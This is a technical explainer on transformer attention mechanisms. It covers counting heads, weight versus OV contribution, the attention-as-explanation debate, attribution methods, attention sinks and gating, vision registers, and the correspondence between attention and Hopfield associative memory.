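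Small models do learn to count in this way. In *Contextual Counting* (2024), a transformer had to count the 1s within marked regions of a sequence. After training, one head attended only to the 1s in the relevant region and to the start marker, and a formula based on that mixture closely matched the model's output. The models in *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) had to report how often each token occurs. With a start marker and enough dimensions, they reached close to 100 per cent accuracy. Their learned weights differed from the paper's hand-built algorithm, and the attention scores were lower for matching tokens than for different ones. If the sequence length is known, subtracting the number of non-matching tokens from it gives the same count.

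Both studies trained small networks only to count, so they show that training can produce this mechanism but give little evidence of how common it is in language models. The evidence from language models is thinner. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. In the paper's toy version, each token since the break gets a small weight α and the newline gets the rest. With α = 0.05, the newline has 0.70 of the weight after six tokens and none after twenty, where the scheme stops working. The model's heads do put their spare weight on the newline, but each specialises in a different distance from it, and most favour longer tokens, which makes sense for counting characters. Several heads therefore produce the count together, and no single head follows the toy scheme.

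A head can also compare two counts. If opening brackets have a value of +1 and closing brackets −1, and all get equal weight, the output is positive only when there are more opening brackets than closing ones. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such rules in GPT-2 small and isolated a few, but found a simpler kind of competition much more often. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes "English" more likely, but "Montreal" attracts weight and makes it less likely. Over a quarter of the features they examined in the first layer had a suppressing rule like this, which a reader would miss by looking only at the tokens that support an output.

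### Why a weight is not a contribution

If one token has a weight of 0.9 and the OV circuit transforms it into a vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output. Another token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi et al. (2020) measured both quantities in BERT, an encoder that reads text in both directions, on 992 Wikipedia passages. For each token, they multiplied the attention weight by the length of the transformed vector. Typical lengths were between 0.78 and 1.22 times a head's average, so the weight alone is a fair approximation for most tokens. In the most variable head, though, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

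The correction matters most for punctuation and for the special markers that separate passages. These tokens get very large weights in BERT, but their transformed vectors are short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the two largely cancel out. That explains the earlier finding that changing the separator's weight hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT reduces the influence of common words through the OV circuit, so the reduction doesn't appear in a map of attention weights.

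They then used the attention of a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights alone and 25.0 with the corrected measure. The gain is modest, because the weight-based result varied by several points between training runs. The effect was larger when they matched the attention to the English word the model was about to produce, instead of the one it had just read, which gave a weight-based error of 47.7 per cent.

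Length is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out direction. Two tokens that add (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) both score 0.5, although together they add nothing, and a long vector may have no effect on later layers if it points in the wrong direction. Friedman and colleagues avoid part of this problem by multiplying the weight by the component of the transformed vector along one chosen feature, which keeps the sign and counts only what affects that feature.

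### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Papers at the time often highlighted the high-weight words in a text, as if those words were the reason for the output. Most of the experiments in this debate tested text classifiers built on recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information forward, and these classifiers had a single attention layer on top of it.

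Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, kept each word's vector fixed in such models and shuffled the attention weights 100 times per input. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. In one negative film review, where "waste" had most of the weight, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. For each input, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. For many inputs they found almost completely different weights. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where positive cases depend on a few telling words and moving the weight changed the result.

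Suppose there are two tokens, with vectors h₁ and h₂ and weights w and 1 − w. The output is then h₂ + w(h₁ − h₂), so changing w has little effect on the prediction if the vectors are nearly the same or if the classifier ignores the difference between them. A recurrent network makes similar vectors likely, since it spreads information from each word over its neighbours. Jain and Wallace's measurements support this. They compared the weights with the gradient, which estimates how much a small change to each word would change the output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking, the average for classification tasks was between 0.08 and 0.47 with recurrent networks, and between 0.65 and 0.81 when each word's vector contained no information about its neighbours.

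Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence had even less effect, so the weights did carry some information. Next, they removed items one after another until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models whose word vectors contained context, ordering the removals by gradient changed the decision sooner than ordering them by weight for more than half the documents. In models without context, ordering by weight did about as well as ordering by gradient, or better.

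In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that some of these tasks hardly needed attention. When they trained models with all attention weights fixed as equal, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. If equal weights work that well, shuffling the learned weights can't reveal much. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had invented new weights separately for each input, without showing that any single model would produce them.

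So they trained one. Its training rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions while using different attention weights on every input. This succeeded to a considerable extent, though the weights couldn't move as far as in the input-by-input search without affecting the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter then imposed various sets of weights on a simple network that sees each word without context, to find out whether the weights pick out informative words. These are its F1 scores:

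| Source of the weights | IMDb film reviews | Short film-review sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Original model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial model | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, and the adversarial weights did much worse on three of them. This is good evidence that training had put weight on informative words, but it doesn't show that the original model depended on those weights for a given prediction, which was Jain and Wallace's question. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accept this. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output, and they warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

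Shuffling and removal usually change which token has the most weight, so a large effect can't show whether a head is weighting or selecting. A small effect is evidence against both descriptions, at least for that input.

### Attribution in current language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the earlier debate relied largely on encoder models and classification tasks. A language model that generates text has many layers of heads, which makes its attention harder to summarise in one picture.

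Attention averaged over heads often fails to separate success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a language model to use a certain word. When the word was otherwise very likely, its mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention if the model went on to use it and 0.012 if it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found something similar when five Llama and Qwen models had to count the words in a list. Attention was spread over the list almost equally in a condition where the models failed and in one where they succeeded, which rules out the idea that it had collapsed onto a few words. However, both papers average over layers, which could hide a few heads that behaved differently.

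Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, address this by giving each head its own coefficient. They remove parts of the context, record how much the model's output changes, and fit the coefficients so that a weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts those changes. Their method is about as accurate as ones that need many removals for every new text, but takes much less computation. Simply averaging attention over heads had proved unreliable. So the weights contain information about which tokens influenced an output, but researchers need interventions to learn which heads' weights to trust.

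Generated text adds another complication, because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Suppose a model works out a subtotal from two numbers in the prompt, then combines it with a third number to get its answer. If 0.8 of the influence on the answer comes from the subtotal and 0.2 directly from the third number, an attribution method that counts only direct links to the prompt credits the third number alone. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) build a graph of influences among all the tokens, with the shares for each generated token summing to one, and add up the influence along every path. The first two numbers then share the 0.8. Across several models and datasets, this method improved the faithfulness of attributions by up to 40 per cent on average.

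## Attention weight that carries little information

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head has to distribute all of its weight at every position, even when no token holds information worth moving. Spreading this weight over ordinary tokens would add an unneeded mixture of their values to the residual stream. In most language models, many heads instead put it on a token that contributes almost nothing, usually the first one in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt almost 80 per cent of the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker at the start.

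### How a head adds almost nothing

A sink of this kind needs a high score and a short value vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the high score to a few feed-forward blocks in the early layers, which write enormous numbers, called massive activations, into a few dimensions of certain tokens' vectors. These numbers persist because later layers only add to the residual stream. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard size, which shrinks the other numbers in these vectors almost to zero. The attention layer therefore receives nearly the same vector for such a token in every text, and computes nearly the same key from it. A head whose queries point in that key's direction reliably gives the token a higher score than the others.

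*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's key vector is shorter than average, so its high attention score comes from the small angle between key and query. The token's value vector is also much shorter than average.

If a head attends to ten tokens, with a score of 6 for the sink and 0 for each of the others, the sink gets 0.978 of the weight. If the sink's value has length 0.1 and the other values have length 5, the head's output has length at most 0.21. If one of the other tokens then matches the query with a score of 10, that token gets 0.982 of the weight, and the output has length about 4.9. The same head can therefore go from doing almost nothing to making a large change without a built-in switch.

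Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that a head may also need only part of its weight. If the sink takes 0.7 of the weight and its value vector is zero, the head adds 0.3 times the mixture it would have added without the sink.

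Some heads do nothing on certain types of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting the code, but not the Wikipedia text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing a head with a strong sink had consistently little effect. Such heads may still be useful, since a head that is dormant on exam questions may be active on code, and other heads may compensate for the missing one.

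Models produce the high scores that cause attention sinks through different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found a circuit that depends on learned constants in the queries. Other models lack one or another of its components and still have sinks.

### The discovery in streaming models

Kobayashi and colleagues had already found large weights on short value vectors at BERT's separator token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted language models to run indefinitely, as a chatbot might. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, so its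 predictions were useless. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was 5.60, so the tokens must have mattered mainly for their position rather than their content.

Softmax's denominator explains the size of the failure. In the ten-token example, the nine ordinary tokens together have 0.022 of the weight. If we delete the sink, they share all the weight, so each one's weight becomes about 46 times as large. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a full-sized mixture of irrelevant values, and the same happens in many other heads at once.

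Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens become sinks because, under causal attention, every later token can attend to them. Among the 160-million-parameter models they trained, an ordinary one needed several initial tokens to stream well, but one trained with the same learned placeholder at the start of every text needed only the placeholder.

### When sinks form in training

Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its weight on average. By this measure, 99 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink on natural text and 91 per cent on random tokens. When the input repeats a single token, the figure is zero. All the vectors are then identical, so they all have massive activations and no token scores higher than the others.

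The team then trained many small models, with about 60 million parameters, and changed one thing at a time. In the standard setup, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. They were weaker with low learning rates and absent with too little training data. Changing the training texts could also move the sink. When the team filled the first two positions of every text with random tokens, the sink formed mostly on the second. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, it formed there.

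The most informative changes were to attention itself:

| Attention in the small models | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Extra learned key with a value of zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Extra learned constant added to the output | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid weights, scaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid weights, left as they are | 0.4% | 3.70 |

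A sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so all the weights can be small at once. Sinks disappeared when the weights no longer had to sum to one, and came back when that requirement was restored. When heads had an extra key with no information attached, the weight went to that key instead in 73 per cent of them. This is strong evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, at least in small models. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid weights reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, though the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

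### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

Each attention layer mixes vectors from different positions, and too much mixing makes the vectors hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help deep models by slowing this mixing. They set an upper limit on how much one token can affect another by adding up all the routes between them, counting each route as the product of the attention weights along it. With one head per layer, a route that moves between ordinary tokens in three successive layers, with a weight of 0.1 each time, counts for only 0.001.

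"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" reports an experiment that changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread. It spread much further when the start marker was removed. But removing the marker may damage the model in other ways. In the paper's own small models, which were trained with a marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. It is therefore hard to tell whether the effect spread further because the attention sink was gone or because the model was damaged.

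The over-mixing account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost none, and the number rose as the training texts got longer. In the Llama 3.1 family, with a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with sinks was 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion.

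Both results also fit the simpler account, in which a head just needs somewhere to put unused weight. A longer text contains more irrelevant tokens that would otherwise share this weight. A larger model has more heads, and each may be needed less often. Gu and colleagues saw the trend with size in only one of the five model families they compared.

The accounts differ on shallow networks. Over-mixing builds up over many layers, so a network with a single attention layer shouldn't need protection from it. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others. It learned to use a sink with a value close to zero. A sink can therefore form without over-mixing, although over-mixing may still explain why deep models have so many sinks.

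The two explanations also differ on the length of the sink's value vector. If sinks only had to stop changes in one token from spreading to others, a long value vector would work as well as a short one, provided it was the same in every text. Gu and colleagues gave their extra key a fixed value vector and tested increasing lengths. At a length of 20, the attention weight moved from the extra key back to the first token, whose value vector the model could learn to keep small. This supports the idea that heads need a way to add nothing.

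Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, raise a further problem for the over-mixing account. A head could also avoid mixing by having each token attend only to itself. It would then change each vector without moving information between positions, much as a feed-forward layer does. The over-mixing account doesn't explain why sinks are more common than this pattern. They answer that, over a wide range of conditions, a head can produce a sink with smaller parameters than this pattern requires. Training usually penalises large parameters, and Gu and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty, up to a point, produces more sinks. Súkeník and colleagues also prove that, under conditions they checked in trained models, a head outputs zero for a token if and only if that token attends to the sink.

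The evidence so far suggests that sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one. Avoiding over-mixing is a plausible reason why deep models learn to use them so much.

### Letting a head output nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to add nothing, giving them another way should make sinks disappear. The smallest change is to add 1 to softmax's denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. Xiao and colleagues trained a model this way, but it still needed other initial tokens for stable streaming. One likely reason is that a fixed score of 0 is too low. If ten real tokens also score 0, the added token gets only about 9% of the weight.

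GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, has a learned offset s in each head, which adds e^s to the denominator. With s = 5, the empty option gets 0.94 of the weight in the same example. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this share and doesn't rescale the rest, so the remaining weights can sum to much less than one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) mentions reports that this makes training more stable.

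Yet sinks remain in GPT-OSS's middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the first token also supplies a constant that the model adds to its vectors. An offset with no value vector can't supply this constant. If so, some sinks do more than absorb unused weight. This hypothesis seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that, in small models, an extra key with a value of zero removed the first-token sink completely.

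Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, use a gate instead. After a head has mixed the values, the model multiplies each number in the result by another number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the residual-stream vector at the current position. A gate near zero silences the head, whatever the attention weights are. The team tested this in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token:

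| Gate | Average weight on the first token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Separate, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't turn a head off, and it leaves the sink almost unchanged. This fits the idea that sinks substitute for an off switch. The table also shows that most of the improvement in perplexity doesn't come from removing sinks, since the shared gate leaves nearly two-thirds of the weight on the first token but achieves 85 per cent of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the flexibility that a gate between W_V and W_O adds to the OV circuit, which is otherwise a linear map.

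The sink may matter more on long inputs. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, the model with the gate scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the one without it scored 79.5. After the team extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The team suspects that the sink's high attention score no longer works properly once the position encoding has changed, but they haven't tested this directly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence doesn't go beyond this length or 15 billion parameters.

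A gate doesn't always remove the sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) inserted an end-of-sequence marker at various points in a text. The strongest sink moved to the marker in 88 to 95 per cent of cases without a gate and in 71 to 99 per cent with one. The gate reduced the weight on the marker by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4.

### Background patches and registers

Sinks also form in vision transformers, which have no causal mask to give the first patch of an image an advantage. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that some patches have unusually long vectors, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes these patches as lying in uninformative areas such as plain background. One of these vectors is much better than an ordinary patch's vector for classifying the whole image, so the model seems to overwrite background patches with information about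 the image as a whole.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* addresses this by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The model can use them in place of the background patches, and it discards them at the end. The 2025 paper shows that retraining is unnecessary. It traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and redirects those neurons' output to an extra token when the model runs, which works about as well as trained registers.

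A token that holds information about the whole image doesn't fit the usual idea of a sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, define a sink as a token that receives a large weight but contributes little. Fesser and colleagues define it by weight alone, then examine what the head adds. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token and adds almost nothing, that token's value vector must be short. If the value vector has ordinary length, the head adds nearly the same vector at every position, which they call broadcasting.

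They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Deeper in the model, sinks had values of normal length, and the updates were close to multiples of a single vector. Interventions supported the distinction. For the sinks with short values, setting the value to zero hardly changed the model's final patch vectors, but giving the sink an ordinary patch's value, or blocking attention to it, changed them considerably. For the broadcasting sinks, removing the value did matter.

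A version of DINOv2 with registers also had both types of sink, but mostly on the registers, so registers give sinks a better location. Gating removed the sinks that add nothing but produced more that broadcast, so it replaces only one of the functions of sinks.

Models that combine vision and language also have sinks among their image patches. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that irrelevant patches with large attention weights have massive activations in the same dimensions as the language model's start marker. *Mind the Spike* (2026) stopped the patch that would become a sink from attending to the text token with massive activations. This suppressed the patch's own massive activations in 75 to 100 per cent of images, so these visual sinks seem to depend largely on the sink in the text.

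*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines whether the same heads also locate objects. The object filled only 0.3 per cent of the image, so a head with 0.8 of its image attention on sinks could still have given the object about 50 times its proportional share. Such heads instead gave it a tenth of its proportional share, while heads with less than half of their image attention on sinks gave it 10 to 30 times its proportional share. An attention map averaged over all heads combines these two groups and can highlight background irrelevant to the answer.

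### What a sink does to each description

A head that puts 0.98 of its weight on a sink token whose value is close to zero passes the test for selection, because its output stays close to zero when all the other tokens are dropped. To find out whether the head has selected any information, one also has to set the top token's value to zero. If that changes nothing either, the head has concentrated its weight on the token without taking any information from it.

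The weighting description needs more care, because a sink's weight matters even when its value is zero. If such a sink's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the other tokens' total weight doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The head's output also doubles, although the proportions among those tokens stay the same. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure would give the sink a contribution of zero, which is correct for what it adds to the output but omits how much it reduces the other tokens' contributions.

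If attention to a sink is described as retrieval, the lookup succeeds but returns almost nothing. The query matches the key closely, but the key is nearly the same in every text, so the match carries no information about the text's content. A broadcasting sink in a vision model is closer to retrieval because its value can carry information about the image, although every position receives much the same information.

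Sinks may also affect whether the name mover heads in GPT-2 small count as performing selection. These heads put 0.58 of their weight on the correct name. If most of the remaining 0.42 goes to the first token, they select the name and pass it on at a little over half strength. If it goes to the other words in the sentence, they may be mixing several values.

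## Retrieval: attention as an associative memory

A computer's main memory stores each item at a numbered address, and a program needs that number to read the item. An associative, or content-addressed, memory instead takes a partial or damaged copy of an item as a cue and returns the stored item most like the cue. An attention head also finds tokens by resemblance, comparing its query with their keys, and its formula is closely related to one step of the Hopfield network, a much-studied associative memory.

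### Hopfield's network and its limited capacity

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns in the connections between its d units, each of which has a value of +1 or −1. The strength of a connection is the product of its two units' values, summed over all stored patterns, so units that usually agree push each other towards agreement. To recall a pattern, the network starts with its units set to the cue, then repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of the sum of the other units' values, weighted by connection strength.

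Apart from a small correction for each unit's connection to itself, the total push is the sum of the stored patterns, each multiplied by its dot product with the current state. For example, a network of eight units might store two patterns, A = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). If the cue is A with its first value flipped, its dot product is 6 with A and −2 with B. The sum 6A − 2B is (4, 8, 4, 8, −8, −4, −8, −4), which has the same signs as A, so the network recovers A.

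The term from B is interference, and it grows with the number of patterns. When the state is one of N random patterns, that pattern contributes d to each unit's push (up to sign), while the others contribute random amounts that typically add up to about √(Nd). Once N is a large enough fraction of d, the interference flips units that should stay as they are. In *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, Burns (2024) gives the limit as about 0.138d for very large networks, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. In *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) note that this figure allows small errors. If the network must hold every random pattern without error, the limit is below d/(4 ln d), which is about 36 patterns for 1,000 units.

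Later versions store more patterns by weighting them with a steeper function of the dot product. In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield used the nth power, which allows a number of patterns proportional to d^(n−1). The classical network is the case n = 2. In 2017, Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential and raised the number to 2^(d/2). With an exponential, the matches of 6 and −2 in the example become weights of e^6 and e^(−2), so A outweighs B by a factor of about 3,000 instead of 3.

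### From stored patterns to attention

Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to patterns made of any real numbers. Let ξ be the state of the network, and let the columns of a matrix X be the stored patterns x_1 to x_N. Each state has an energy:

E = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖² + constant

The first term is low when ξ matches a stored pattern well, and the second stops ξ from growing without limit. The number β determines how strongly the best match dominates. At a minimum, the gradient of E is zero, which gives ξ = X softmax(βXᵀξ). The update rule replaces the current state with the right-hand side:

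ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The update never raises the energy. The first term is concave, so its linear approximation at the current state is never below it. Adding the second term to the approximation gives an upper bound on the energy that is exact at the current state. The bound is lowest at ξ_new, so the energy at ξ_new is no higher than at the current state.

The rule corresponds to attention, symbol by symbol:

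| Hopfield network | Attention head |
| --- | --- |
| State ξ | Query |
| Stored patterns, inside the softmax | Keys |
| β | 1/√d, or 0.125 for keys of 64 numbers |
| softmax(βXᵀξ) | Attention weights |
| Stored patterns, outside the softmax | Values |
| ξ_new | The head's weighted sum |

Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the cue is (0.8, 0.3). The cue's dot products with the patterns are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.8.

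| β | Weights | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.553, 0.335, 0.112 | (0.44, 0.34) |
| 10 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | (0.99, 0.01) |

The network returns the first pattern almost exactly when β = 10, but when β = 1 it returns a blend that matches none of the three, much like the average from a wide kernel. The equivalence holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that a particular head retrieves anything.

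### Where the network settles

If one keeps applying the update, the state approaches a fixed point, which the update leaves unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues describe three kinds.

The first kind of fixed point lies close to a single stored pattern. In the example with β = 10, a second update gives (0.99995, 0.00005), and further updates change almost nothing. The second kind is a global fixed point near the mean of all the patterns, which occurs when none of them stands out. With β = 1, every cue in the example eventually leads to (0, 0.436), while the mean is (0, 0.333).

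The third kind, a metastable state, lies near the average of a few patterns that resemble each other but not the rest. Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (−1, 0), and β is 10. If the cue is (1, 0.1), the first update gives (1, 0.01) and the second gives (1, 0.001). The network settles at (1, 0), halfway between the two similar patterns, so it can't recall either of them even from a perfect cue.

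Which kind occurs depends on β and on each pattern's separation, defined as

Δ_i = x_i·x_i − max over j ≠ i of x_i·x_j

This is how far a pattern's match with itself exceeds its match with its closest rival. The separation of (1, 0) in the first set is 1, and that of (1, 0.1) in the second is only 0.02. If the cue is at distance r from pattern i, and M is the length of the longest pattern, Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the error after one update is at most

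2(N − 1) M exp(−β(Δ_i − 2rM))

provided the fixed point is no further from the pattern than the cue is. For the first example with β = 10, the limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.009. The bound is loose, but it shows that the error shrinks exponentially as βΔ_i grows, just as the weight on rival tokens shrinks exponentially with the gap in scores.

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their separation is close to their squared length. The number of random vectors that can be drawn before two come too close together grows exponentially with the dimension, and so does the number of patterns the network can store. But the theorem guarantees few patterns in low dimensions. For β = 1, patterns of length √(d − 1) and a failure probability of 0.001, it guarantees about 11 patterns in 75 dimensions, about 450 in 128 and more than 10^22 in 750.

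These are minimums for random patterns, and the keys in a real text aren't random. Two nearly identical keys are enough to produce a metastable state, however large the capacity. When a head has to return one of several similar words, the distance between their keys probably matters more than how many tokens the head could store.

### Sorting BERT's heads

Ramsauer and colleagues examined which of these regimes trained heads operate in. For each query in a pre-trained BERT model, they counted the smallest number of tokens that together receive 0.9 of the weight. They then classified each head by its median count relative to the number of tokens N.

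| Class | Median count | Count for 512 tokens | Where it is common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, very large | More than N/2 | More than 256 | First layer |
| II, large | N/8 to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III, medium | N/32 to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| IV, small | N/32 or less | 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

Most heads averaged over part of the text, which the team interprets as metastable states. They suggest that the medium-sized averages in the last layers collect the information the task requires, but they didn't test this. They propose replacing the broad averages in the first layer with averages whose weights depend only on position and follow a bell curve. In a BERT head that reads 512 tokens, the replacement uses 1,024 parameters to set the weights, compared with 98,304 in W_Q and W_K. If a head can be replaced in this way without loss, the retrieval description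 is wrong for it, because its weights never depended on a cue.

The team also tracked a smaller BERT model during training. Many heads in its middle layers moved into class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the loss fell sharply for the second time, and then barely changed. The timing suggests that the move and the drop in loss are linked, but the team does not settle whether the move helps the model or is a harmful side effect.

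The count measures how widely a head spreads its weight, but it is weak evidence about retrieval. A class IV head may still blend 16 tokens. It may also put most of its weight on BERT's separator marker and so add almost nothing. A count of weights after one update also doesn't show that the head's output is near a fixed point.

### One update and separate values

A Hopfield network repeats the same update until its state settles. An attention layer makes one update and adds the result to the residual stream, which the next layer processes with different matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues answer that one update is usually enough when the patterns are well separated, as in the example with β = 10. With β = 1, one update is not enough. It gives (0.44, 0.34), which still depends on the cue, while repeated updates end at (0, 0.436) whatever the cue. For a head that blends its inputs, we can therefore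 learn little from the fixed point about what the head adds.

The other difference is in how the values are computed. In the derivation by Ramsauer and colleagues, they are the keys multiplied by one more matrix, so they can't contain any information that the keys have lost. A transformer computes its values directly from the residual stream, so a head can match tokens on one property and return another. Its output then isn't a new query of the same kind, and the proof that each update lowers the energy doesn't apply to it.

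A memory that returns the pattern it matched is auto-associative, and one that returns something else is hetero-associative. Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" is hetero-associative, since the match is partly on the preceding word, "Mary", and the result is "Sue". Burns points out that attention has the hetero-associative form, but that training could still align the key and value matrices. A head could then be auto-associative, hetero-associative or a mixture of the two.

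Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, start from a design that has this separation built in, a memory that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. It stores each pair of a key k_n and a value v_n by adding the table of products k_nᵀv_n to a matrix M. Multiplying a query q by M returns

qM = Σ_n (q·k_n) v_n

which is a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Scaling the dot products and putting them through softmax turns this into attention. If the keys and values are identical, the memory is auto-associative, like Hopfield's.

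Keys and values are separate because finding an item and representing it have different requirements. A book's index helps a reader find a subject but doesn't contain what the book says about it. Good keys are easy to tell apart, while good values preserve the content accurately, even when that makes two values similar.

Gershman and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation. The memory held pairs of keys and values, each of which started as two random numbers between 0 and 1, and each pair belonged to one of two classes. The memory was trained to return a class's label, (0, 1) or (1, 0), when queried with a key from that class. Training moved the keys of the two classes into opposite quadrants of the plane, where their dot products are easy to distinguish, and moved the values towards the labels. Adding a third class, labelled (1, 1), gave a similar result. The simulation shows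 that training can give keys and values different roles when it can adjust them independently. It doesn't show how far their roles diverge in a transformer, where both depend on the same residual-stream vector.

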